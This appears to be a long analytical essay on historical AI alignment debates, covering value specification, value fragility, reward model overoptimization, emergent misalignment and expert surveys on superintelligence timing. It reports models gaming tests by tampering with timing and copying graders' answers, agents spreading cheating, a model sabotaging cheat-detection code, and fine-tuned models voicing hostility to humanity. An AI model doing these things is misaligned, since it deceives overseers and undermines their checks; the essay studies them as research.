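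MIRI's writers did not predict that a superintelligence would be bad at language, although a common account of this dispute says they did and that GPT-4 proved them wrong. Bensinger wrote in 2013 that a superintelligent "genie" should understand a wish better than the person who made it. A MIRI research agenda said it would not be enough for a system to be "smart enough to figure out the intended goals", because someone would also have to build it to pursue them. The agenda compared a system that understood those goals without pursuing them to people who learn that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction and still use contraceptives.

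They did expect AI to become dangerous before it could understand language, or at least not long after. In 2010 a commenter on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this argument took place, wrote that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Yudkowsky replied "Well said" and added that he would have to try to remember the line. He only endorsed the sentence, though writers sometimes credit him with it.

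The commenter was answering someone who could imagine a computer understanding a sentence but not ruling the planet. The commenter argued that sixty years earlier, a skeptic might have accepted that a computer would one day play a legal game of chess but laughed at the idea of it beating grandmasters. That advance took a few decades, and the commenter thought going from understanding English to controlling the Earth would probably take no longer. The comparison is about timing, not whether an AI would be safe.

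The prediction could still come true if it is read as a claim about decades. But "only modestly harder" gave little reason to expect so much useful work in the years in between. GPT-4 could follow complicated English in 2023, when AI was still well short of human scientists. Bensinger later admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not foreseen systems as good with language as GPT-3 or GPT-4 "so early", before AI could match people in general science. He called it "an update to some of our models of AI".

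This weakens the 2013 argument more than his remark suggests. Bensinger's programmers had to define a goal in code for a machine that could not yet read. Developers today write instructions in ordinary English, as Anthropic does in Claude's constitution, and train a model that already knows what most of the words mean. If the training goes wrong, they can often see it and try again, because the model is not yet powerful enough to stop them.

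Bensinger did not think that good language ability in AI would help people much in controlling a superintelligence, and he asked his critics for concrete ways it could. One proposed making AI systems reason in written text so that people could read the steps. Bensinger welcomed the example but doubted that it, or several more like it, would solve a major part of the problem.

### The mother in the burning building

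Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), wrote the story that people on both sides most often cite. You are in a wheelchair, and your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. In your pocket is an Outcome Pump, a device with a tiny time machine inside. It resets time again and again until it gets a future that it is set to keep. You can also give different futures different chances of a reset, and the device then changes how likely each one is:

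weight of a future = its ordinary probability × (1 − its reset probability)

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a coin flip has a 99 percent chance of triggering a reset if it lands heads and a 1 percent chance if it lands tails. The weights are 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 for heads and 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 for tails, so tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads.

The device does not take instructions in English, so you hold a photograph of your mother up to its scanner, which finds her. You set the reset probability to fall as she gets farther from the center of the building. You shout "Get my mother out of the building!" for luck and press Enter. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air.

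Some invented numbers show why the device makes the explosion more likely than a rescue. Suppose a firefighter has a 1 in 10 chance of carrying her 30 meters away, and the device keeps one in a million of those futures. An explosion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of throwing her 100 meters, but the device keeps half of those futures because she is so far away. The rescue then has a weight of 0.0000001 and the explosion a weight of 0.00005, so the explosion is 500 times as likely.

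You could add a rule against explosions, but in Yudkowsky's next version your mother falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. You would also need rules for her burns, her state of mind, the family dog's life and so on, because each affects how good the outcome is. He concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

Nobody needs to tell a current language model any of this. If you typed the same plea to one, it would tell you to call the fire department and give them the address and your mother's floor. If you could reach her by phone, it would probably suggest telling her to close the doors between herself and the fire, keep low in the smoke and signal from a window. A model connected to a phone line might place the emergency call itself. It would take your plea as a request to save her life, although you mentioned only the building, and if you asked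 whether blowing up the gas main would count as success, it would say no.

The Outcome Pump and the language model do different jobs. The pump searches every physically possible future and forces one of them to happen, while the model suggests or takes a few ordinary actions. A fair comparison would replace the pump's distance measure with a language model that reads a description of each future and scores it. The explosion would then score very badly and the firefighter very well, without anyone having to list exceptions.

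The pump would still be dangerous if the model ever made mistakes. Suppose one future in a million is terrible but wrongly gets a top score. A pump that searched a billion futures would find about a thousand of these. In some, the description might be misleading, or something terrible might happen that no person or model thought to consider. This is a serious worry about powerful search, but it differs from the one in the story, where the measure of success was hopeless from the start.

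### Barnett's argument

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, the researcher Matthew Barnett (2023) divided the old problem into two parts. The first, value specification, is producing a function that ranks outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. The second is getting an AI to pursue the outcomes that the function ranks highly. Barnett argued that MIRI had called both parts hard, and that its writers should have revised their views because GPT-4 made the first look much easier.

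Barnett argued that people could use GPT-4's judgments about human values. An AI that merely understands values might lie about them or say nothing, but people could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good or bad and usually get a reasonable answer. He expected later models, which would also handle images and other kinds of input, to do this well enough to serve as an adequate human value function. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand people, and he warned against the second reading at the top of his post.

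MIRI's writers replied that making the AI care had always been the hard part. Nate Soares recalled people saying that of course an AI could read Wikipedia, watch some humans and work out what they valued. Bensinger said the main difficulty was aiming a superintelligence at any chosen goal at all, and that choosing the right goal was a smaller but nontrivial step. In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the top of his story about the burning building. He wrote that the story was about the complexity of what an AI would have to *want*, and that the example was "not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all".

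The old texts support part of what each side says. Yudkowsky is right that the Outcome Pump does not misunderstand English, since he wrote in the original that it takes no English input. He is also right that a goal can be complicated even for a machine that understands it. But he compared the wish to "a giant lookup table" of judgments about every possible path through time, and wrote that special cases would never be enough. A reader could reasonably conclude that getting all those judgments into a machine would be extremely hard. The device in the story also grants wishes too literally, so readers who took it as a parable about AI were not being careless.

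The same goes for Bensinger's essay. He distinguished knowing from caring, as the title says, but he also wrote that programming an AI to understand "Be Friendly!" seemed "at least as difficult as just programming Friendliness into it". That claim about the difficulty of specification has aged badly. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task", and his 2017 talk used the example of an enchanted broom that floods a room because its instructions leave too much out. These passages make it hard to maintain that getting an AI to care was the only problem anyone had in mind.

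Part of the confusion comes from the word "care". As Barnett pointed out, Bensinger's genie pursues exactly the goal that its programmers wrote. It "doesn't care" only in the sense that it has no interest in what they meant to write. To make it care, the programmers would have had to write a better goal. When people say today that GPT-4 might not care, they mean that training may fail to make a model pursue a goal that its developers can describe well. In 2013, much of the difficulty of making an AI care was in specifying the goal, so MIRI can't use the old phrase to show that specification was never a large part of the problem.

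Barnett's case also has a weak spot. His standard was the judgment of an average person, which is lower than the standard in some of the old texts. A page on the explanatory website Arbital, which Barnett assumed Yudkowsky had written, described a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns what people truly value "in all its glory". A model that gives sensible answers about a paragraph of text falls far short of that. Barnett answered that nobody should need such a perfect function to avoid extinction, and he quoted Yudkowsky's later statement that he was asking only for an AI that would not kill everyone. But an approximate function good enough for answering questions may not be good enough for a superintelligence to maximize, for the same reason that a rare scoring mistake matters so much with the Outcome Pump.

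In 2024 he restated his point more simply and admitted that he had been careless with his language. Around 2015, he wrote, people on LessWrong commonly expected developers to give a general AI a specific goal, which it would follow exactly, to a disastrous extreme. Large language models (LLMs) usually do what a user means instead. He concluded that the old concern was "misguided when applied to the behavior of current LLMs". The word "current" matters, but his conclusion fairly described how the models of that time behaved in ordinary use.

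### Models that know the aim and cheat anyway

One of Yudkowsky's older arguments did not depend on programmers writing the AI's goal by hand. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, had objected in 2006 that a machine clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. Yudkowsky replied with a thought experiment about training, which Loosemore quotes. Suppose that programmers train a neural network on a million pictures labeled happy or not happy. None of the pictures shows a molecule-sized smiley face, so nothing guarantees that the network will classify one correctly. An AI that uses the network's output as its goal can then look for such cases. The AI may still know what a human face is, because the network that supplies its goal is separate from the rest of its knowledge.

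Reward models today are much better than that network, since they are built from language models that have already learned a great deal about people. But a model can still score well on them, or on the automatic tests that developers use to score programming work, without doing what the score was meant to measure. This is called *reward hacking*. For example, a model asked to make a program pass its tests might change the tests.

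METR described many cases of models cheating on tasks in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). In one, it asked OpenAI's o3 model to make a program run faster. The model found the correct answer the grading code had already computed, returned it as its own, and interfered with the timing so that its program appeared very fast. o3 cheated in about 30 percent of attempts on one set of AI research tasks, where it could see how METR would score it, and in fewer than 1 percent on a larger and more varied set.

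METR found that these models could recognize that their behavior was not what the user intended, and that they rejected such tricks when asked about them, so misunderstanding the request does not explain why they cheated. Cheating anyway is close to what Loosemore thought a coherent system could never do. The models are also much more like his swarm of weak constraints than his logical machine, so a design that responds to context does not by itself prevent the problem.

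The o3 case also differs somewhat from Bensinger's genie, because no programmer gave the model a flawed definition of speed that it had to follow forever. Training had rewarded it for high scores, and it had apparently learned to seek them in some situations but not others. The difference between 30 percent and less than 1 percent is hard to reconcile with a single fixed goal and suggests habits that depend heavily on circumstances.

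Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) tested one such circumstance, the behavior of other agents, in 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

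An agent that sees a cheat accepted might reasonably infer that the people in charge don't mind, and a skeptic could call that a misunderstanding of what they want. But Vaid found that rejecting the cheat gave little protection, and METR's models used their tricks even though they could tell, when asked, that users did not want them.

The cheating in these studies, which took place in tests and programming tasks, is much less serious than putting people on a dopamine drip, and a person who looks closely can often catch it. Most people who ask a model for help still get roughly what they meant, as Barnett said. The studies are strong evidence that a system can understand an intention and still not follow it, but much weaker evidence about what a system far more capable than its developers would do.

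Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. His argument doesn't require a seed AI or a programmer who writes the wrong utility function. He can also accept everything that Pinker said about intelligence and the interpretation of speech, because a model that understands its graders well is better at finding out what they will miss.

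## Davis: could an AI learn human values from what people have written?

Loosemore, Brooks and Pinker all thought that a powerful AI would have to understand people. Ernest Davis agreed, and he suggested using that understanding to make the AI safe. He set out the idea in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published in 2015.

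### Davis's minimum standard

Davis thought the book's opening chapters were the best survey he had seen of the possible routes to superhuman intelligence, but he was much less impressed by what Bostrom wrote about ethics. Bostrom had argued that any definition of a moral term must "bottom out in the AI's programming language" and finally in operations on memory registers, which makes the programmer's task look nearly hopeless. Davis replied that people in the 1960s had used the same kind of argument against machine intelligence in general. Bostrom had also said that ethics was comparable in difficulty to computer vision, but he was assuming that somebody would solve vision, which is a central problem in AI.

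Davis considered understanding ordinary human ethics "one of the easier problems facing AI". A machine would need this understanding to follow a story. It would also need it to manipulate people, as Bostrom expected a superintelligence to do, because a manipulator who seems completely amoral is at a great disadvantage.

He then proposed a rule. The programmers choose a group of admirable dead people, whom the AI already knows about from biographies on the web, and tell it, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." The people have to be dead because Bostrom would predict that the AI would change the minds of living people. Davis pointed out that children learn morality partly in this way, and that anyone can understand the rule. He admitted that nobody could use it until an AI understood a great deal, but he thought that was equally true of Bostrom's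 solutions.

Davis meant the rule as a minimum. Bostrom wanted an AI to search for a truer morality than ours, but Davis objected that it might conclude that humanity deserved to be replaced. He said he would feel safer with a superintelligence guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700.

1700 is a poor choice of date because many people whom Europeans admired at the time accepted slavery, and Davis wanted a rule that would stop an AI from enslaving us. The dead also had no opinion on many things an advanced AI might do, such as copying a person's mind. Choosing the people carefully would help with slavery but not with these new cases. Still, the rule is modest, since it only requires the AI to avoid certain actions, not to create the world that the chosen people would have liked best.

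### Bensinger's reply

Rob Bensinger answered for MIRI in February 2015, in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. He called the review one of the more substantive critiques of MIRI's assumptions that he had seen. He also corrected several of Davis's paraphrases, noting, for example, that Bostrom had never said building an intelligent machine would be easy.

Bensinger argued that developers might not have to solve every problem in AI before they built a general intelligence, but that ethics would be harder to leave to the machine. They could build one that couldn't see and ask it to work out vision. They could easily check its progress, because anyone can tell whether a program recognizes a cat. Progress in ethics is harder to check because people disagree about the answers, and a machine with bad ethics may be just as powerful. This was a good argument, and the success of reinforcement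 learning in mathematics and programming has since supported it.

Bensinger also repeated his point that a machine can understand morality without becoming moral. This point was enough to answer Davis's remark that he could not see what would stop an AI from following a morality it understood.

Bensinger tested Davis's rule by imagining an AI that does what Gandhi would want. If programmers write this goal into a seed AI, they have to rely on "our own fallible attempts to operationalize concepts" such as "Gandhi" and "preference". If they wait until the AI is intelligent enough to work out the concepts for itself, they must already have made it safe. He added more cautiously that the rule "may still admit of non-obvious loopholes".

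The dilemma leaves out systems like today's language models, which can predict what Gandhi would have thought of a plan but are too weak to overpower the people who test and correct them.

The word "fallible" also needs support. Any definition of Gandhi's preferences will contain mistakes, but a program that misjudged his opinion of railways could still be right that he would have opposed the extermination of humanity, which is all Davis had asked for. The mistakes would be fatal only if small errors in a machine's values had enormous effects. Bensinger did not argue for this in his reply to Davis. He referred readers to his 2013 essay on the genie, where he had called Friendliness "an all-or-nothing target" because value is "fragile and complex".

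His explanation in that essay doesn't fit the phrase very well. He wrote that a half-good machine editing its own morality was at least as likely to move toward 40 percent goodness as toward 60 percent. This is a reason to worry about drift, but it assumes that a machine can partly hit the target, which means the target isn't all-or-nothing.

### "Value is Fragile"

The idea came from Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), which claimed that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morals reliably and in detail. Yudkowsky was happy to imagine an unfamiliar future, with strange beings pursuing pleasures he could not understand, but he thought it would come about only if somebody's values favored it.

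Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom. A mind with nearly all human values but no desire to avoid repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever. In another example, the mind cares about the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend but not about whether the discovery or the friend is real. In a third, it makes real discoveries but nobody is conscious to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky wasn't sure this was possible.

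He did not expect evolution or intelligence to restore the missing value. Any efficient agent will explore for a while to learn what works, but most possible agents would then stop exploring and use the best option they had found. In his view, the human wish for a steady supply of novelty is a peculiarity of how we evolved.

"A single blow and all value shatters," Yudkowsky wrote. In the next sentence, which is less often quoted, he added that not every single blow would do this, but that more than one possible blow would. He also said that a full defense would draw on three-quarters of what he had written for the blog *Overcoming Bias*, and that he would just "deliver the conclusion". He later compared a goal system to a phone number, because if you dial nine digits out of ten correctly, you don't reach someone who is 90 percent similar to the person you wanted.

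People have used "fragile" for three different claims about human values. The first is that they are too complex for any short formula to capture. The second is that an approximation of them is useless, because a nearly right goal produces a future worth nearly nothing. The third is that an approximation fails under extreme optimization, even if it works well in ordinary use.

The claim that human values are complex has held up well. Nobody has found a short formula for them, and developers now get machines to act decently by training models with billions of learned parameters, not by writing a definition. But the complexity of values did not refute Davis, because he expected the AI to learn about morality by reading, which did not require anyone to write morality down for it.

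The phone number analogy is meant to show that an approximation of human values is useless. It works only if a small error in a goal ruins the result, as one wrong digit connects you to a stranger. Some things do work this way, but a map with one street missing is still useful to most drivers.

### Two goods and 100 units

Suppose a society has 100 units of resources to divide between comfort and novelty, which it values equally. An optimizer whose objective includes comfort but leaves out novelty will keep moving resources from novelty to comfort. Whether this is disastrous depends on how the two goods combine into total value. The table compares adding the square roots of the amounts with adding their natural logarithms.

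| Units left for novelty | Sum of square roots | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| 0.01 | 10.1 | 0.0 |
| approaching 0 | approaches 10 | falls without limit |

Under the square-root rule, the society still keeps about 71 percent of the best possible value after losing all its novelty, but under the logarithmic rule no amount of comfort makes up for the loss. Yudkowsky was in effect claiming that novelty, contact with reality and consciousness all follow the logarithmic rule. He may be right about some of them, but people disagree about which.

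The table also shows that the damage depends on the strength of the optimizer. An optimizer that stops when 10 units are left for novelty does moderate damage under either rule. The result is catastrophic only under the logarithmic rule, and only if the optimizer keeps going until a small fraction of a unit is left.

Now suppose the optimizer's objective includes both goods but weights them wrongly, giving 60 percent of the weight to comfort and 40 percent to novelty. Even if it maximizes this objective fully, it will leave about 31 units for novelty under the square-root rule and 40 under the logarithmic rule. In this example, the wrong weights lower the total value only slightly, from 14.1 to 13.9 under the first rule and from 7.82 to 7.78 under the second, whereas omitting a good can eliminate all of the value.

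*On the fragility of values*, a post from the same online community, makes a similar point about a machine that maximizes the sum of human values and some unrelated goal. The machine could still produce a good world if satisfying human values took little away from the other goal. The post concludes that values are "reasonably robust" once somebody has spelled them out fully, and that the danger lies in defining them.

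### A theorem about missing goals

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the University of California, Berkeley, proved a more general result about missing goods. They imagined a person who cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so nobody can raise every attribute forever. The person gives a robot a proxy goal that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot improves the world by that measure for as long as it can.

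If the robot ends up at a fixed state, every attribute missing from its goal will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could trade a little of a missing attribute for more of something in its goal, so it would not yet be at a fixed state.

This need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. The main theorem says when it will be one. It needs two conditions:

1. Any sufficiently large change to the world makes it either impossible or bad for the person. This holds, for instance, if more and more of one attribute is worth less and less compared with the resources it uses.
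2. At least one attribute missing from the goal can fall low enough to do terrible damage.

Under these conditions, the robot will eventually push the person's well-being below any given level, whichever attributes the person put in the goal and however the robot optimizes it. The square-root society avoids this because it doesn't meet the second condition. Novelty can't go below zero, and zero novelty isn't terrible there.

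Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is the hardest. When the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the goal, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens with every other pair of attributes.

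The theorem is good evidence that an approximation fails under extreme optimization, but not that an approximation is useless, since the website improved for a while. The theorem also assumes that the robot gives the missing attributes no weight and that nobody changes its goal.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell got a different result when they relaxed these assumptions. A robot that leaves the attributes missing from its goal as they were can safely improve the rest. A person can also keep updating the goal so that it always includes whatever matters most at the moment. Updating works if the robot does not waste resources, change the world faster than the person can react, or interfere with the updates. Safety writers had often doubted that an AI would meet the last condition, so under the theorem, part of the argument about fragile values depends on whether people can correct an AI.

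### Grace's faces

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, thought Yudkowsky had tested the wrong kind of error. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she noted that he set a whole component of human values to zero, whereas a system trained on a lot of data is more likely to get many things slightly wrong.

Grace's example was a website that shows faces of people who do not exist. You could call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose does not look like a face. But the neural network behind the website almost never leaves out the nose, although nobody gave it a definition of a face. Grace showed eight of its faces without picking the best ones, and they all looked normal. She had once seen a face made of neon green goo, but she guessed that developers could make such errors very rare if they wanted to.

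A person writing down human values might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. Grace suspected that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, and that people had not revised their conclusion for deep learning. She also pointed out that people's values differ. If a future shaped by another person's values would be acceptable to you, so would one shaped by an AI whose values differed from yours by about as much. Safety then depends on how close an AI's values must be to a person's, which nobody had measured.

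Critics answered that the website draws typical faces, whereas an AI with a goal would look for the best possible outcome. If you searched for the image that a face detector scored highest, you might get something that no person would recognize as a face. This is a serious objection to the analogy, but it assumes that an AI would treat its idea of a good outcome as a score to maximize. People do not usually treat their own ideas this way. When they look for a friend, for example, they do not search for the person who would most strongly activate the part of the brain that recognizes friends.

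Grace's argument is enough to reject the claim that an approximation is useless. Today's assistants have learned only approximately what people want, yet hundreds of millions of people find them useful. She acknowledged that training could also fail by producing a system that has quite different goals and pretends to have the intended ones. Such a system could be dangerous even if it understood human values perfectly.

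### What extreme optimization adds

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to state the best argument for fragility in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024). It rests on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. A slightly wrong measure of value may agree fairly well with the true one over the ordinary range of options, but a very powerful optimizer searches a far larger range, including arrangements of matter that nobody has ever seen. If the two measures no longer agree there, the option that scores highest on the wrong one may be no better, by the true one, than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth almost nothing to us.

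Carlsmith did not think this was conclusive, because someone would have to explain when and why the two measures stop agreeing. He also noticed that the argument has an awkward consequence, because it applies to people as well as machines. Some of his friends would be content to repeat one blissful experience forever, or to live in a convincing simulation. On Yudkowsky's account, a powerful optimizer with these friends' values would destroy nearly everything of worth. By the same reasoning, two people who disagreed slightly about the best kind of happiness could be as dangerous to each other as an AI is to both. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has a reason to doubt the argument, though a defender could answer that people resemble each other far more than they resemble machines.

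Carlsmith returned to the subject in a 2025 essay about how human-like an AI's motives need to be. For the sake of argument, he accepted that a machine with slightly wrong long-term goals would create a worthless world if it optimized them hard enough. He concluded that developers should instead build an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power.

He compared an AI that cares about honesty with one that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that agrees with honesty throughout training. Each AI uses its concept to reject dishonest actions, so it only has to classify actions correctly. An image classifier can recognize cats reliably even if the picture it scores highest looks nothing like a cat. Similarly, the AI that cares about schmonesty may be just as safe in practice, provided that the two concepts still agree in the dangerous cases it meets.

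Davis's rule has the same form. An AI that follows it rules out the plans that its admirable people would have seriously opposed, then chooses among the rest for other reasons. Even with a somewhat inaccurate picture of Gandhi, it would rule out extermination. Bensinger's worry about loopholes still applies. If the AI is also vigorously pursuing some goal, it will look for harmful plans that pass the test, and a rule with many gaps will let some through. Carlsmith took this problem seriously, especially for an AI with very many ways to take over.

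Experiments have tested the general pattern on a small scale. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment, because having people judge every answer would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one, then optimized a language model's answers against the smaller models, both with reinforcement learning and by generating *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest score. As optimization continued, the scores from the smaller models kept rising, but the scores from the large model peaked and then fell.

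When they kept the best of *n* answers, the stand-in's score followed a simple curve:

score = *d* × (α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far the optimization has moved the answers from what the model would normally write, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β reflects how quickly errors in the imitation reduce that improvement. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The score reaches its peak of 1 when *d* is 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. It falls back to zero when *d* is 4, but that would take far more optimization, equivalent to choosing the best of about 24 million answers. Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models, trained on more data, gave higher peaks.

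Later researchers found partial remedies. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) combined several reward models and trusted an answer only if the more pessimistic models also scored it highly, which greatly reduced the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) reported less encouraging results in *Helping or Herding?*, because reward models trained on the same data often share the same mistakes. Another approach is to limit how much the system optimizes, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works that propose such limits.

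A theorem with clear conditions supports the claim that an approximation fails under extreme optimization, and experiments show the same rise and fall. The failures in the experiments were bad answers rather than catastrophes. The claim is untested for a superintelligence, and it would matter only if the machine pushed some approximate measure of value as far as it could.

Yudkowsky has moved away from the boredom example. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he said that his 2025 book with Soares "does not go very hard on the old Fragility of Value thesis". He thinks current methods are too crude to produce an AI that has every human value but one. He expects training to get some values roughly right on familiar cases, and the highest-scoring outcomes elsewhere to be very different from what anyone hoped. This argument is closer to Gao's curves than to *Value is Fragile*, and it no longer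 depends on a programmer forgetting an item on a list.

### Emergent misalignment

Davis expected an AI to learn about morality from its reading. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, gave a reason to think this reading could affect what an AI wants as well as what it knows. Evolution could not make our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of a gene. A language model has concepts like honesty and harm before its developers begin to shape its behavior, so training can use them.

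An accidental and alarming discovery gave this idea some support. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless, and trained it further on 6,000 examples of programming help. In every example, the user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI.

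The researchers then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with programming. On eight questions they had selected, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a wider set of questions, the rate was about 6 percent. The model recommended dangerous things to bored users and said that AI should enslave humanity. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes chose leading Nazis, nearly the opposite of the admirable people on Davis's panel.

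Betley and colleagues also trained one model on secure code and another on the same flawed code with a harmless reason added to the request, such as a class on computer security. Neither model changed in this way. The change therefore depended on what the original examples implied about the assistant, which was that it would secretly harm the person it was helping, rather than on the code itself.

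A safety writer can take this as evidence that good behavior is fragile. A few thousand narrow examples, which a company might include by mistake, made the model behave badly on subjects the examples didn't cover. The effect also appears when nobody chooses bad examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks. It then misbehaved in other ways, and in 12 percent of attempts it sabotaged code meant to detect cheating.

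A skeptic can cite the same experiments for the opposite conclusion. In *Value is Fragile*, a mind loses one value and keeps all the others, so it can be kind, curious and honest and still ruin the future. But in Betley's model, attitudes to code, to users and to humanity all got worse together, which suggests that it had learned something like a general difference between good and bad characters. If values are linked in this way, training a model to be good in some respects should help to make it good in others. Yudkowsky said that he had not expected the result and, for roughly this reason, called it possibly the best AI news of the year so far.

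The damage is also easier to repair than the word "shatters" suggests. Researchers at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on a few hundred good examples could return a model like Betley's to normal. MacDiarmid and colleagues prevented most of the wider misbehavior by telling the model during training that cheating was allowed. It still cheated, but cheating no longer seemed to train it to be the sort of AI that betrays people.

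Both readings are fair because they concern different questions. These experiments are mostly evidence about how easily training can change a model's character, while *Value is Fragile* was about how much would be lost if a goal were slightly wrong. The experiments also depended on people who noticed the change and could correct it.

Davis was right that a machine could learn a usable account of human ethics from what people have written, and he saw this years before language models showed it. He was wrong to think that getting the machine to follow that account would then pose no great technical difficulty, since the model that invited Nazis to dinner had also been trained on plenty of text about admirable people. Bensinger was right about this difficulty, and his warning about loopholes was suitably modest. His earlier phrase "an all-or-nothing target" was an overstatement when he wrote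 it, because his arguments at the time showed at most that some omissions would be disastrous if a machine optimized without limit.

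## Ng and Etzioni: was it too early to worry, and what did experts think?

Andrew Ng thought it was too soon to argue, as Davis and Bensinger had, about how a powerful AI would behave. After Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking warned that AI could wipe out humanity, he said in an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he saw no "realistic path" to such a disaster from the systems he and his colleagues were building.

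### Overpopulation on Mars

The forum post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* quotes Ng comparing worries about dangerous AI to worries about pollution on Mars. In a few hundred years, he said, people may have colonized Mars, and pollution there may be killing them. If someone asked him today how he could not care about those deaths, he would answer that "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said dangerous AI might also be hundreds or thousands of years away, but that he didn't know.

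Ng claimed both that dangerous AI was far off and that nobody could do useful work on it yet. Safety writers, including Muehlhauser, mostly answered the first claim, but they could disagree with Ng about when to start without thinking AI was close. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), an article on the World Economic Forum's website, presents the view of advocates who expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to, but wanted to begin anyway because they thought safety would take "several decades of research and coordination effort", much as addressing climate change does.

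Russell put the argument most clearly in 2019, when he wrote that the right time to start on a problem depends on when it will arrive and how long a solution will take. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could know in advance how long the work would take. He also thought Ng's Mars analogy was misleading, because nobody was trying to move billions of people there, while people were already putting enormous resources into making AI more capable. Russell compared this to planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they got there.

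A little arithmetic shows why a distant date is a poor reason to wait. Suppose a solution takes *d* years of work and researchers wait *w* years before they begin:

chance of being too late = P(dangerous AI arrives within *w* + *d* years)

Suppose the safety work takes 20 years, and the chance that dangerous AI arrives is 10 percent within 20 years and 25 percent within 30. Researchers who start today have a 10 percent chance of finishing too late, and those who wait a decade have a 25 percent chance. These odds are the same even if the most likely arrival date is a century away.

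Ng could have accepted the formula and disputed *d*. If researchers waited ten years and learned enough in that time about how the AI would work, the job might take them 8 years instead of 20, and they would finish in 18 years rather than the 20 needed if they started today. The asteroid example leaves out this possibility because physicists already know how asteroids move, whereas in 2015 nobody knew how a dangerous AI would work. Russell's reply refutes the argument that a distant problem can always wait, but it doesn't show that early work would help.

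### Etzioni's poll

Oren Etzioni had teased Bostrom for giving a talk without data. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers with long records of important work. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records that the only question was when the fellows thought "we will achieve" superintelligence, which Bostrom defined as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

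Eighty of them, or 41 percent, replied. None chose the next 10 years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years and 20 chose never. BioEdge quoted one fellow as saying, "Centuries most likely. But not never."

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he could count 92.5 percent of the fellows as agreeing with him. *MIT Technology Review* published his article under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

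Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, and Etzioni used his answer as evidence that he wasn't worried. Bostrom thought that experts gave too little weight to late dates, and he had written that his book did not depend on a breakthrough being near.

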